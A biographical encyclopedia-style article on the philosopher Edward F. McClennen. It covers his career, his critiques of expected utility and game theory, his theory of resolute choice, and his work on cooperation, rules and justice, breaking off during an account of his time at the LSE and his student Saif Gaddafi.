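# Edward F. McClennen: career and work in decision theory and social philosophy

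## Education, early posts and first work on justice and games, 1936 to 1981

Edward Francis McClennen II (16 August 1936 – 2 November 2013), Ned to his friends, was an American philosopher. He worked on decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He also wrote on social philosophy, especially on what makes a society just. His best-known idea is resolute choice, the view that a rational agent can carry out an earlier plan even when they would choose differently if deciding afresh. He developed it most fully in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

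Leiter Reports' *In Memoriam*, an obituary by the philosopher Anthony Fisher and McClennen's wife, Ellen Esrock, lists McClennen's posts in order but does not date the early ones. The dates below come from the artist and philosopher Adrian Piper's memoir, *In Memoriam* (2013), and from Syracuse University's *Retired Philosophy Professor Edward McClennen Dies* (2013).

- Purdue University, then Lehman College of the City University of New York (before 1976)
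- Washington University in St. Louis (associate professor by 1976)
- Bowling Green State University, as Ohio Board of Regents Eminent Scholar in Moral and Social Philosophy (before 2000)
- London School of Economics, as Centennial Professor of Philosophy (from 2000)
- Syracuse University, as professor of philosophy and political science (2003 to 2013)

He also taught as a visitor at Harvard (in 1978), Pittsburgh, Rutgers, Rochester, Western Ontario and Amsterdam.

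### From Michigan to St. Louis

McClennen was born in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and took his BA in philosophy in 1959 at the University of Michigan, where his father, Joshua McClennen, was a professor of English. According to Piper, he then became a founding member of Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the American left-wing student organisation launched at Port Huron, Michigan, in June 1962. Piper adds that he came to decision theory because he wanted his fellow members to make more rational decisions. Piper is the only source for both claims. Neither obituary mentions SDS, and Piper first met McClennen in 1976. But the two corresponded about decision theory until the end of McClennen's life, so the story may well have come from him.

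McClennen received his PhD from Johns Hopkins in 1968. Maurice Mandelbaum supervised his dissertation, *Justice as an Object of Rational Decision*, which dealt with Thomas Hobbes, David Hume and John Rawls. Rawls, a Harvard philosopher, did not publish *A Theory of Justice* until 1971. According to Piper, McClennen later learned that one examiner had refused him honours for connecting Hobbes and Hume with an "unknown" contemporary. For the rest of his career, McClennen continued to work on the problem in the dissertation's title, whether people who each choose rationally can thereby have reason to accept principles of justice.

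By 1976 McClennen was travelling from St. Louis to Cambridge to discuss work with Rawls. Piper, then a graduate student in Rawls's seminar, met him in a café during one visit, and they discussed Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, under which no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking can meet a short list of plausible conditions. In 1978, while McClennen was teaching at Harvard, he and Esrock invited Rawls and his wife, Mard, to dinner. Many people wanted to be Rawls's friend by then, and the Rawlses were surprised and pleased to be the only guests. Piper writes that McClennen had become a close friend of Rawls long before most others saw his worth as a friend, and that the evening strengthened the friendship.

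### Expected utility and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Nearly everything McClennen wrote takes issue in some way with expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing means to one's ends. Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. An even chance of a utility of 10 or 2 therefore has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, so the theory ranks it above a guaranteed 5.

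The usual argument for choosing this way comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who derived the rule in the 1940s from conditions on preference. Two of these conditions matter most for McClennen.

Ordering requires that an agent's preferences rank all options consistently, whatever else is available. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must prefer tea to water, and must not switch from tea to coffee when cocoa is also available.

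Independence requires that an agent who prefers gamble A to gamble B still prefer A when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third gamble C. Suppose the agent must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives him A on heads, the second gives him B on heads, and both give him C on tails. Tails seems to give him no reason to choose one toss over the other, and on heads he prefers A, so he should choose the first. The argument is attractive, but it assumes that the value of a gamble depends only on its branches taken separately. An agent who cares about the spread of possible results, or about the worst of them, may reject that assumption.

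Von Neumann and Morgenstern also need a more technical condition, continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. This rules out any outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs every possible gain.

An agent who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Applying the same standard to two people at once leads to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. In the table the row player's payoff comes first.

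| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

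### Quarrels with game theory, 1972 to 1978

In 1972, four years after his doctorate, McClennen published *An incompleteness problem in Harsanyi's general theory of games*. The paper challenged John Harsanyi, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, and proposed a different concept of rational behaviour from that of orthodox game theory. Harsanyi rejected the proposal in *Notes on the so-called incompleteness problem*. He argued that it did not fit how intelligent egoists behave in real life, clashed with the way game theory defines payoffs, and would be "highly dangerous" as a practical guide.

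The complaint about payoffs is the deepest of these, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. For game theorists, a payoff includes everything a player cares about, such as fairness and the other person's welfare. So if a player can have 4 and settles for 3, either the payoffs misdescribe him or he has chosen against his own preferences. Anyone who calls cooperation rational in that game, without changing the numbers, has to explain how the act with the lower payoff can be rational. Cooperation is also dangerous, since the table shows that a cooperator who meets an egoist gets 0. McClennen spent much of the next forty years working on an answer.

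His other target was the theory of two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For these games, von Neumann and Morgenstern recommend maximin, which means choosing the strategy with the best worst result. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that, if both players may randomise, the most one player can guarantee equals the least the other can hold them to. This amount is called the value of the game.

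Maximin does not follow from expected utility alone. In matching pennies, for instance, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The first player can guarantee an average of 0 by tossing the coin, which is the maximin strategy. If this player thinks the opponent will show heads with probability 0.6, showing heads has an expected utility of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is better than tossing. If the player expects the opponent to toss as well, every strategy has an expected utility of 0, so expected utility gives no reason to prefer tossing.

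The game theorists Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1990), in *A Neo2Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, credit McClennen's 1976 paper with noting that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not imply their claim about good play. Daniel Ellsberg, and later Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, had also found the argument for maximin incomplete, but according to Hart and colleagues they did not discuss how it related to utility theory.

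A defender of maximin might reply that the special structure of a zero-sum game supplies what the axioms lack. The German philosopher Spohn (1982), in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, reconstructs two such arguments. The first is that a public theory of rational play must recommend an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player would want to leave on learning the other's. Spohn answers that this holds only if the theory singles out one strategy for each player, which it may not be able to do. In the second, each player reasons that a rational opponent will do him as much harm as possible, and so looks to his security level, the least he can get. Spohn doubts that maximin can be a basic rule, because it gives absurd advice in many other situations, and he wants a principle that explains where it applies. He proposes keeping expected utility as the only rule and treating the opponent's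 choice as one more uncertain fact about the world.

Hart and colleagues instead added an axiom. Roughly, a player is never better off when two of his own strategies are each replaced by an average of the two, since he loses control, and never worse off when the same happens to his opponent. This let them derive a ranking of games by value, but only by weakening independence. For example, a bet that pays 1 if an opponent shows heads and −1 if the opponent shows tails has a value of −1, because the opponent will show tails. The reverse bet also has a value of −1. Mixing the two half and half gives 0 whatever the opponent does, but under full independence a mixture of two equally good bets can be no better than either. Hart and colleagues also point out that a reason to rank games by their value is not automatically a reason to play maximin strategies.

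McClennen returned to the subject in "The Minimax Theory and Expected-Utility Reasoning", his chapter in *Foundations and Applications of Decision Theory* (1978), a two-volume collection he edited with Clifford Hooker and James Leach. The collection grew out of an international workshop the three held at the University of Western Ontario in the spring of 1975. The editors wanted a theory of decisions broad enough to include social, political and economic theory, and they treated game theory as one especially clear part of it. If game theory belongs to decision theory, a special rule for games needs a justification from general principles of rational choice, and the minimax gap becomes a problem for decision theory as a whole. The first volume also contains two chapters on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice and arranged the prizes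 accordingly.

### Rawls against Harsanyi

Maximin is also used in the theory of justice. Rawls asked what principles people would choose in an "original position", where they do not know which place in society they will occupy. Harsanyi had used a similar device since the 1950s, but he and Rawls drew opposite conclusions from it.

Take two societies. The first gives half its people 10 and the other half 2; the second gives everyone 5. Harsanyi's impartial observer assumes an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility. For that observer the first society is an even gamble on 10 or 2, worth 6, and it beats the second, worth 5. The result is utilitarianism in its average form. Rawls refuses to assign the probabilities and looks to the worst off, who have 2 in the first society and 5 in the second, so he prefers the second. (Strictly, as Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain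 in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, Rawls does not measure utility. He counts primary goods such as liberties, opportunities, income and the bases of self-respect. The example supposes that the two measures agree.)

Harsanyi objected to giving the worst off absolute priority. Suppose that in the first society one person in a hundred has 2 and the rest have 10. The average rises to 9.92, yet maximin still prefers 5 for everyone. Fleurbaey and colleagues report his warning that such an extreme rule could have extreme consequences in redistribution, possibly even civil war. They are not persuaded that it must have such consequences. Economists have often used maximin to work out ideal tax systems, and the results have not been extreme, because taxes that destroy the incentives of the rich leave less to give to the poor.

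The example also shows that the axiom at issue is continuity, which requires some mixture of 10 and 2 to be exactly as good as 5. For Harsanyi, a ⅜ chance of 10 and a ⅝ chance of 2 meets this requirement. Under maximin no mixture does, because any chance of 2, however small, makes the mixture worse than 5. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the disagreement to this axiom. Maximin in its simplest form also violates independence. If both options are mixed with an even chance of 0, the worst result on each side is 0, so the preference for 5 disappears. Rawls's fuller version breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off group, which restores the preference but still violates continuity.

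In Moehler's (2018) view, an axiom cannot settle the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi, because the dispute is moral and only looks technical. On this reading, Rawls leaves out probabilities to protect the separateness of persons, while Harsanyi's assumption of an equal chance of being anyone expresses an ideal of impersonal concern for everyone's utility.

McClennen approached the dispute as a decision theorist. His paper "Constitutional Choice: Rawls versus Harsanyi", which Philosophie.ch's *Edward F. McClennen* dates to 1981, begins with two ways of justifying principles for ranking social arrangements. The first is to work out what a representative person would choose under radical uncertainty. McClennen noted that Harsanyi had anticipated this approach, which people associate with Rawls. The second, familiar from Arrow, is to place reasonable constraints on any function that turns individual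 rankings or utilities into a social ranking, and see whether only one function can satisfy them. Harsanyi had contributed to that approach too.

McClennen cited Paul Samuelson's 1952 paper on the independence axiom and Isaac Levi's work on indeterminate probabilities, which allows a rational person to hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Harsanyi's argument is open to challenge on both points because it requires independence and a single definite probability, the same for every place in society. McClennen later argued, most fully in 1990, that nobody had shown independence to be a requirement of rationality. If he was right, Harsanyi cannot derive the principle of average utility from impartial choice by appealing to rationality alone. That would not be enough to establish Rawls's position, however, because a person who does not accept independence may give the worst position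 extra weight, but far from all the weight.

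## Resolute choice and the 1990 book

In 1983 McClennen published the paper "Sure-Thing Doubts". The title refers to the sure-thing principle, the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 version of independence. It says that a result two options share should not affect the choice between them.

Many people's preferences break this rule. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised two choices that show this. The first is between $2,400 for sure and a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 33/34 and otherwise nothing. The second is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. People commonly take the sure $2,400 in the first and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the second. Even a small risk matters a good deal to them when the money is otherwise certain, but when the odds are already poor, they care more about another $100 than about one percentage point.

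Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, preferring the sure money means that

u($2,400) > 33/34 × u($2,500).

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives

0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500),

so the 34% chance of $2,400 ought to win as well. The preferences also violate independence, because the long-odds pair is just the short-odds pair with each option mixed with a 66% chance of nothing.

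One response is to call such people irrational, and another is to doubt the axiom. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, lists McClennen's 1983 paper among works that relax independence to allow such choices.

Defenders of independence replied, without relying on intuitions about gambles, that people who violate the axiom get into trouble when they make decisions in sequence. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, traces one of the best-known versions of this argument to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa in 1968. In it, a person says at 8:55 which of two prizes he will take at 9:05 if a draw at 9:00 entitles him to choose. Should his answer differ from what he will actually take at 9:05? Should it depend on what he gets if the draw goes the other way? Anyone who answers no to both has accepted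 independence.

The economist Peter Hammond later developed this line of thought into a formal derivation of both ordering and independence. McClennen considered it the most formal and complex argument of its type and made it the main target of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He did part of the work on the book as a fellow of the National Humanities Center in North Carolina in 1986–87.

### Four conditions on dynamic choice

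Dynamic choice is choice made in steps over time. Decision theorists usually draw it as a tree, with points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens next, and outcomes at the ends of the branches. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice point he might reach.

Hammond started from the principle that acts should be valued by their consequences. In the chapter *Rationality conditions on dynamic choice*, McClennen splits this principle into simpler conditions, so that a reader can accept or reject each one separately. There are four:

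- Simple reduction covers problems in which a single choice at the start settles everything. The agent must rank the plans exactly as he ranks the gambles they lead to.
- Agreement between a tree and its one-step form means that it makes no difference whether the agent must carry out a plan step by step or can set a machine at the start to carry it out for him. (McClennen's name for this is normal-form/extensive-form coincidence.)
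- Dynamic consistency is agreement between what the agent plans to do at a later point and what he does there.
- Separability requires him to choose at a later point as if the decision began there, ignoring earlier plans and lost possibilities.

Each condition looks harmless, but together they imply independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B in a straight choice and faces a tree where chance gives him C with some probability and otherwise lets him choose between A and B. Separability requires him to treat that choice as a fresh one if he reaches it, so he takes A. Dynamic consistency then requires that his plan at the start be to take A. He must pick the same plan if he can fix it in advance by a single choice, because the tree and its one-step form must lead to the same choice. By simple reduction, preferring that plan means preferring the gamble "A or C" to the gamble "B or C" at the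 same odds, as independence requires.

A similar argument yields ordering, including the ban on switching between existing options when another is added. McClennen points out in *Introduction and sketch of the main argument* that this ban usually goes unstated. Suppose someone who prefers tea to coffee must first accept or refuse cocoa and, if he refuses it, choose between the other two. Under separability, once he has refused the cocoa he must ignore it and take tea. By the same steps as before, he cannot pick coffee when all three drinks are on offer. Applied to every set of options, the requirement also rules out circular preferences. If he preferred tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, any drink he chose from the three would be one he rejects in some pair.

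McClennen finds two of his conditions in Hammond's wording. In *Consequentialist constructions*, he quotes Hammond's statement that the structure of a decision tree "must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behaviour, which amounts to requiring agreement between a tree and its one-step form. The match is imperfect. Lotito explains that Hammond elsewhere counts any sequence of choices as consistent, since every move is a step in some plan, whereas McClennen compares each move with the plan the agent adopted.

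The derivation is sound. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, reached very similar results with almost identical trees, without needing probabilities or utilities. They asked when a person would solve the later part of a problem the same way if it stood alone. Given dynamic consistency, this property is McClennen's separability. Their answer includes an ordering condition and a close relative of the sure-thing principle. So anyone who wants to keep preferences like those over the $2,400 and the $2,500 has to give up at least one of the four conditions.

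### One gamble and three choosers

The same payoffs can be arranged in a decision tree. The agent first faces a 0.66 probability of getting nothing. With the remaining probability of 0.34, he chooses between $2,400 for sure and a 33/34 chance of $2,500.

Before the draw, planning to take the sure money gives the agent a 34% chance of $2,400. Planning to take the gamble gives him a 33% chance of $2,500, since 0.34 × 33/34 = 0.33, and he prefers this second plan. But if the draw goes well, he faces a choice between a certain $2,400 and the gamble, which might leave him with nothing, and he now prefers the $2,400.

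Lotito, following McClennen, adds another option to show how this conflict can leave the agent worse off. Instead of entering the draw, the agent may take a side bet with a 34% chance of $2,401 and a 66% chance of $1. He prefers this bet to a 34% chance of $2,400, because it pays a dollar more either way, but he prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to both. What he gets depends on how he handles the conflict.

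| Chooser | If the draw goes badly (0.66) | If the draw goes well (0.34) | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | $0 | $2,400 | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | $1 | $2,401 | Agreement between the tree and its one-step form |
| Resolute | $0 | 33/34 chance of $2,500 | Separability |

The myopic chooser adopts the plan that looks best now without asking whether he will carry it out. He enters the draw meaning to take the risk, and if the draw goes well he changes his mind and takes the $2,400. If the same draw settles the side bet, he could have had a dollar more whatever happened. Decision theorists call the plan he ends up following dominated, and defenders of independence have this kind of needless loss in mind.

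The sophisticated chooser predicts his later choices and considers only plans that he will carry out. He knows that after a good draw he would take the sure money, so he rules out the plan to take the risk. That leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 or the side bet, and he takes the side bet. He always follows his plan, but he chooses differently in the tree than he would in its one-step form. If a machine could carry out any of the plans for him, he would choose the 33% chance of $2,500.

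The economist Robert Strotz had described both strategies in 1956, for consumers whose tastes change over time. McClennen added the resolute chooser, who adopts the best plan and carries it out because he adopted it. He enters the draw, and if it goes well he takes the risk. If someone had offered him the same two options without the draw, he would have taken the $2,400.

An outsider might now offer, for $1, to make the later choice for the agent and take the risk as planned. The sophisticated chooser has a reason to accept this precommitment, because he could not trust himself to take the gamble otherwise. He then has a 33% chance of gaining $2,499 and otherwise loses $1, which he still prefers to the side bet as long as the fee is small enough. The resolute chooser does not need the service, because he can take the same gamble without it and be $1 better off whatever the outcome.

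McClennen uses this comparison to turn the practical argument against its proponents. In *Formalizing a pragmatic perspective*, he argues that violating ordering or independence need not lead to a dominated plan, and that it is typically myopic choosers who suffer such losses. A sophisticated chooser avoids the myopic chooser's mistake but sometimes gives up something for help that a resolute chooser does not need. If doing worse for no gain counts against a way of choosing, it counts here against separability, which Hammond's argument requires.

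### Cooperation between selves

The comparison matters only if people can be resolute. In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, McClennen takes up the objection that they cannot. A believer in separability will say that people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out, because at each point they will choose as they would in a fresh decision. Someone who sets out to be resolute will then behave just like a myopic chooser. In the example, he will enter the draw, take the $2,400 and be worse off than if he had accepted the side bet. And if nobody can follow the resolute plan, the sophisticated chooser cannot be criticized for not following it.

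McClennen's positive argument treats a person who makes decisions over time as a series of selves with partly different preferences. For such a person, resolute choice depends on a "cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves", according to a passage of the book quoted in Jaffray's *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013). The arrangement is meant to leave the selves better off than if each acted alone.

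The outsider's fee shows how this can happen. If the earlier self cannot rely on the later self, it pays $1 to have the risk taken anyway, and the later self faces the risk with a dollar less. If it can rely on the later self, nobody pays, and both are a dollar better off. Once the draw has gone well, the later self would still like to take the $2,400, much as a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma would still like to defect on a partner who cooperates. But if the later self were known to act that way, the earlier self would not have given it the choice.

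Jaffray describes a case in which both selves gain even though there is no outsider to pay. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Daniel Ellsberg found that people tend to prefer a bet on red, with its known chance of 1/3, to a bet on black. Using dollar amounts in place of Jaffray's symbols, suppose that an agent with this preference can do one of two things:

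- He can take a ticket worth $1, plus $100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.
- He can wait for the coin and then bet. After heads he can have $100 if the ball is red, or $2 plus $100 if it is black. After tails he has the same choice with yellow in place of black.

The ticket's chance of winning $100 is 1/3, whatever the mixture of black and yellow. If the agent's dislike of unknown odds outweighs $2, he will bet on red once the coin has landed. The sophisticated chooser foresees this and takes the ticket, because it offers the same 1/3 chance as red plus a dollar. Yet he could have waited and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails. That plan wins the $100 in the same cases as the ticket and always pays a dollar more. His later self, who places the bet, would also rather be following that plan than holding the ticket.

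The argument from cooperation covers these cases best, because the sophisticated solution involves a loss that both the earlier and the later self would prefer to avoid. The original gamble is different if there is no outsider. Before the draw, the agent prefers the resolute plan to the side bet. After a good draw, he would rather have the side bet's certain $2,401 than a gamble on $2,500. Keeping the resolution then satisfies the earlier self's preference but goes against the later self's, so McClennen needs some other reason for the later self to keep it.

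Hammond's 1976 example of a potential addict raises the same difficulty with changing tastes. A man's first choice is to try a drug and then stop, his second is never to take it, and his last is to become addicted. Once he has started, he will prefer to go on. The myopic chooser becomes an addict, the sophisticated one never starts, and the resolute one starts and stops. The example leaves open whether the later self gains from this resolution, which depends on whether he, with his new tastes, would still rather try the drug and stop than never have taken it. A man who overrates his resolve risks addiction, the outcome he most wanted to avoid. McClennen did not rest the book on such cases, and in *Connections* he describes his main concern as "a very specific problem", that of an agent whose way of evaluating gambles does not fit expected utility.

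Even where both selves gain, one may ask why the later self should keep its side of the bargain, since the earlier self has already acted by then. Jaffray notes that game theorists would treat sophisticated choice as the natural solution for selves who do not cooperate, because each self does what is best for it given what the later ones will do. He gives two reasons to expect cooperation: the selves belong to one person and share some interests, and they cannot hide their intentions from one another. He adds that the earlier self need not dictate everything, since the selves might compromise. These points make cooperation more likely, but a later self could accept them all and still see no reason to pass up the $2,400.

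McClennen answers that having adopted a plan can itself be a reason to follow it. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, he later summarised the book as arguing that the standard model needs revising to allow for rational people's capacity to coordinate with their future selves and to be guided by plans they have deliberately adopted. Seidenfeld, David Gauthier and others disputed parts of this account, and McClennen went on to apply it to cooperation between different people.

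The economist Mark Machina described almost the same behaviour in 1989 without mentioning selves. In his view, a risk that someone has borne can still affect how he values what is left, even after the risk is over. After a good draw, Machina's agent continues to compare a 33% chance of $2,500 with a 34% chance of $2,400, so he still prefers to take the risk. Lotito treats the two theories as substantially equivalent because the agents choose alike. However, Machina's agent does what he prefers at the time, so he has no temptation to resist. McClennen's agent passes up an option he would have taken in a fresh choice, so McClennen has to explain how that can be rational.

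### How much the book establishes

In the chapter *Conclusions*, McClennen says that deriving ordering and independence from the four conditions gives these axioms little support. Since the derivation is valid, someone who finds the conditions obvious will conclude that he must accept independence, but someone who finds it reasonable to prefer the sure $2,400 in one case and the long-odds $2,500 in the other can conclude that at least one of the conditions is not a requirement of rationality. Those who want to keep separability can follow the sophisticated chooser and consider only plans they will carry out, in which case the remaining conditions are too weak to yield either axiom.

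In *Reinterpreting dynamic consistency*, McClennen still uses the theorems to identify where trouble can arise. For any way of evaluating options that violates ordering or independence, there is some decision tree in which an agent who keeps the other three conditions will depart from his own plan. An agent with such preferences therefore needs a way to deal with the conflict, and he can do so by being either sophisticated or resolute.

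This conclusion is weaker than the claim that expected utility theory is false. People who satisfy both axioms never face the conflict, and nothing in the book shows that they choose badly. McClennen denies only that everyone else must be irrational. The publisher describes the result as a theory of rational choice that is "less determinate than many suppose". Two people might rank the same gambles differently, one in line with expected utility and the other not, without either making a mistake. McClennen's case for that conclusion does not depend entirely on resolute choice. Even if nobody could keep a resolution, the sophisticated chooser could still violate independence without suffering the myopic chooser's needless loss, though he might sometimes have to pay for precommitment.

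## Cooperation, rules and justice: Bowling Green, London, Libya and Syracuse, 1985 to 2013

McClennen compared a person's earlier and later selves to two people who can gain by cooperating. He also reasoned in the other direction, that if someone can keep to a plan he would not choose afresh, perhaps two people can keep to an agreement that each could profit by breaking. He made this case in "Prisoner's Dilemma and Resolute Choice" (1985), five years before the book appeared. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players get 1 each if both defect and 3 each if both cooperate. McClennen held that fully rational players who know each other to be rational will cooperate.

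### Cooperation without enforcement

The step from one person to two is easiest to follow in a game from McClennen's *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), in which two players, here called Ann and Bob, take turns. Ann can end the game at once or propose a joint venture. If she proposes it, Bob decides whether to join, and Ann then makes the last choice.

| Course of play | Ann | Bob |
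|---|---|---|
| Ann ends the game at once | 3 | 3 |
| Bob joins, Ann keeps her side | 4 | 4 |
| Bob joins, Ann exploits him | 5 | 1 |
| Bob stays out, Ann protects herself | 2 | 2 |
| Bob stays out, Ann lets him exploit her | 1 | 5 |

Game theorists solve such games by working backward from the last move. If Bob joined, Ann would do better by exploiting him, so Bob would stay out. Ann would then protect herself and get 2. She foresees this and ends the game for 3, although both of them would prefer 4. The obstacle is Ann's own later choice, since Bob would gladly join if he expected her to keep her side of the bargain. She is in the same position as the sophisticated chooser who pays an outsider to carry out his plan. If Ann is resolute and Bob knows it, she proposes the venture, he joins, and each gets 4 instead of 3.

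The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder, because both players have a reason to defect. Each gets 1 more by defecting, even when he is certain that the other will cooperate, so an argument for cooperating has to explain why he should not take the extra point.

McClennen's reply assumes that both players are fully rational, that both know this, and that each can anticipate any conclusion the other reaches. A player who decides to exploit a cooperative partner must therefore expect the partner to have anticipated it. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), McClennen grants that a player would most like the other to trust him while he defects. But players who can anticipate each other's decisions can only get 3 each or 1 each, and a rational player will prefer the way of choosing that leads to 3.

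In McClennen's view, the case for defecting fails because it treats the other player's choice as a fact to which one can only adjust. He regards this as another form of separability, one that requires a player to rank his options exactly as he would if nature settled the other player's move with the same probabilities. People who all reason this way do worse than people who do not, and McClennen also made this complaint against separability in decisions by one person.

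Mutual knowledge protects the players from deception, but it cannot show that cooperation is rational, because if rationality requires defection, each will know that the other will defect. The argument therefore depends on rejecting separability, which is harder to accept here than in Ann's case. Bob's best reply to a trustworthy Ann is to join her, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma the best reply to a trustworthy partner is to defect, so each player has to pass up a point that he could take. The benefits of being known as resolute give him a reason to become resolute, but someone who accepts separability will say that this reason has no force once the partner's cooperation is certain.

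In the 1988 paper, McClennen also answers Harsanyi's old objection that rational cooperation conflicts with the way game theory defines payoffs. He leaves the payoffs unchanged, so a prisoner still prefers fewer years in jail to more. But he distinguishes preferring an outcome in itself from preferring an act in its context. When the time comes to act, the resolute player prefers to cooperate, so he does not act against his preferences.

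On this point McClennen disagreed with the philosopher David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* (1986) describes a "constrained maximizer", someone who forgoes a gain when dealing with others who will do the same. McClennen thought the word "constrained" misleading for his own agent, who chooses the act he most prefers among those open to him. Game theorists can still object that a preference for cooperating belongs in the payoffs, and that including it means the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. McClennen needs to reply that the preference results from the argument for cooperating and so cannot be one of its premises. In 1993 he insisted that his case did not depend on what people happen to value.

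### From games to rules

In a large group, one person can often benefit from what the others contribute without contributing anything. McClennen argues that free-riding cannot be the rational policy for everyone, because if everyone did it there would be nothing to benefit from. Anyone who thinks it rational for some people to contribute and for others to free-ride has to explain what distinguishes the two groups.

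McClennen argues that secrecy makes no difference if everyone can act in secret. In Plato's *Republic*, Gyges uses a ring that makes him invisible to seize a throne. McClennen supposes that everyone has such a ring, and that each person loses more through other people's rings than he gains through his own. Everyone would then be better off if nobody used one.

The situation is different when only a few people can hide their defection. Suppose that a hundred people maintain a scheme that would survive ten defections, and that five of them can defect unseen. Those five seem to have every reason to do so. McClennen replies that the others can spend money on catching them, cultivate hostility towards exploiters, or exclude them. Catching an exploiter may cost more than it recovers, so the others must be resolute about punishment as well. McClennen concedes that even then cheating may sometimes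 benefit the cheater.

He applied the same reasoning to political rules, using a distinction Rawls drew in 1955. Some rules are maxims, which sum up past experience. A driver who avoids the main road at five o'clock can ignore his maxim on a day when the road is clear. Other rules define a practice, and people who take part in it give up the right to decide case by case. A batter cannot ask for a fourth strike by arguing that it would make the game better.

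People who maximise expected utility at every step can treat a constitution only as a set of maxims. Governments can threaten them with penalties, but enforcement is expensive and reduces privacy and freedom, and officials may be reluctant to punish once the threat has failed to deter. Resolute people can treat the constitution as a practice, which they may amend by agreed procedures but do not override whenever that would suit them. McClennen called this attitude an "ethics of rules" and thought that self-interest was enough to support it.

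He expected real societies to begin with enforcement, build up a record of cooperation and then let the "costly props gradually fall away". He thought constitutional politics was a favourable setting for this, because breaches are visible and there is no known last round in which to cheat safely. But his models do not show that this will happen, and a society with a few determined cheats might need its police indefinitely.

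In *Justice and the Problem of Stability* (1989), McClennen took up a similar difficulty in Rawls's theory of justice. People who do not know their place in society may agree on principles out of prudence. Once they learn their places, some of them will do better by breaking the agreement. Rawls therefore needs people to have a sense of justice, an effective desire to act as the principles require. McClennen later cited this paper for his view that people must also refrain from rewriting shared rules to benefit themselves at others' expense.

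A general puzzle about rules underlies all this. No one needs a rule to tell him to do what would be best anyway, and it is unclear why he should obey one that tells him to do something worse. McClennen's answer in 1993 was that people can have reason to keep a rule because they achieve more of what they want by keeping it than by deciding each case afresh. He returned to the subject in "Pragmatic Rationality and Rules" (1997) and in "The Rationality of Being Guided by Rules" (2004), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Rationality*. From this answer it follows that weakness of will is a "sign of imperfect rationality", a phrase that Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* quotes from the 1997 paper. On this view, someone who abandons a good plan for no new reason is making a mistake, even if he does what he most wants at that moment.

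### Bowling Green

McClennen was still at Washington University when the 1988 paper appeared, and by 1993 he held the Regents chair at Bowling Green, in Ohio. After the collapse of the Soviet Union, he helped develop a programme there that brought young scholars from Central and Eastern Europe to the United States. Its funders included UNESCO and the Kennan Institute, a Washington centre for research on Russia and its neighbours.

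According to Fisher and Esrock's obituary, the programme was meant to help the visitors see how new institutional economics applied to their countries. Economists of this school study how rules such as property rights and contract law shape economic life. The subject was close to McClennen's own work. Governments in the region were writing new constitutions and property laws, and needed people to rely on these before there was any record of compliance.

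### London and Saif Gaddafi

In 2000 the London School of Economics (LSE) made McClennen Centennial Professor of Philosophy. Piper regards the appointment as a reward for the 1990 book. He founded and ran a master's programme in Philosophy, Policy and Social Value, whose students could take some courses in other departments. Its best-known student was Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi.

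The fullest account of the episode is *The Woolf Inquiry* (2011), by Lord Woolf, a former Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales. LSE commissioned it after the 2011 Libyan uprising, when criticism of the school's links with the Gaddafis led its director to resign. Woolf drew on many emails from the time and interviewed 64 witnesses, including McClennen.

Saif first applied to LSE in November 2001, for a doctorate. The departments of management, government and development studies turned him down because his application was too poor and nobody wanted to supervise him. Richard Bradley, a philosopher at LSE, suggested that he take a master's degree first, and Saif was put in touch with McClennen.

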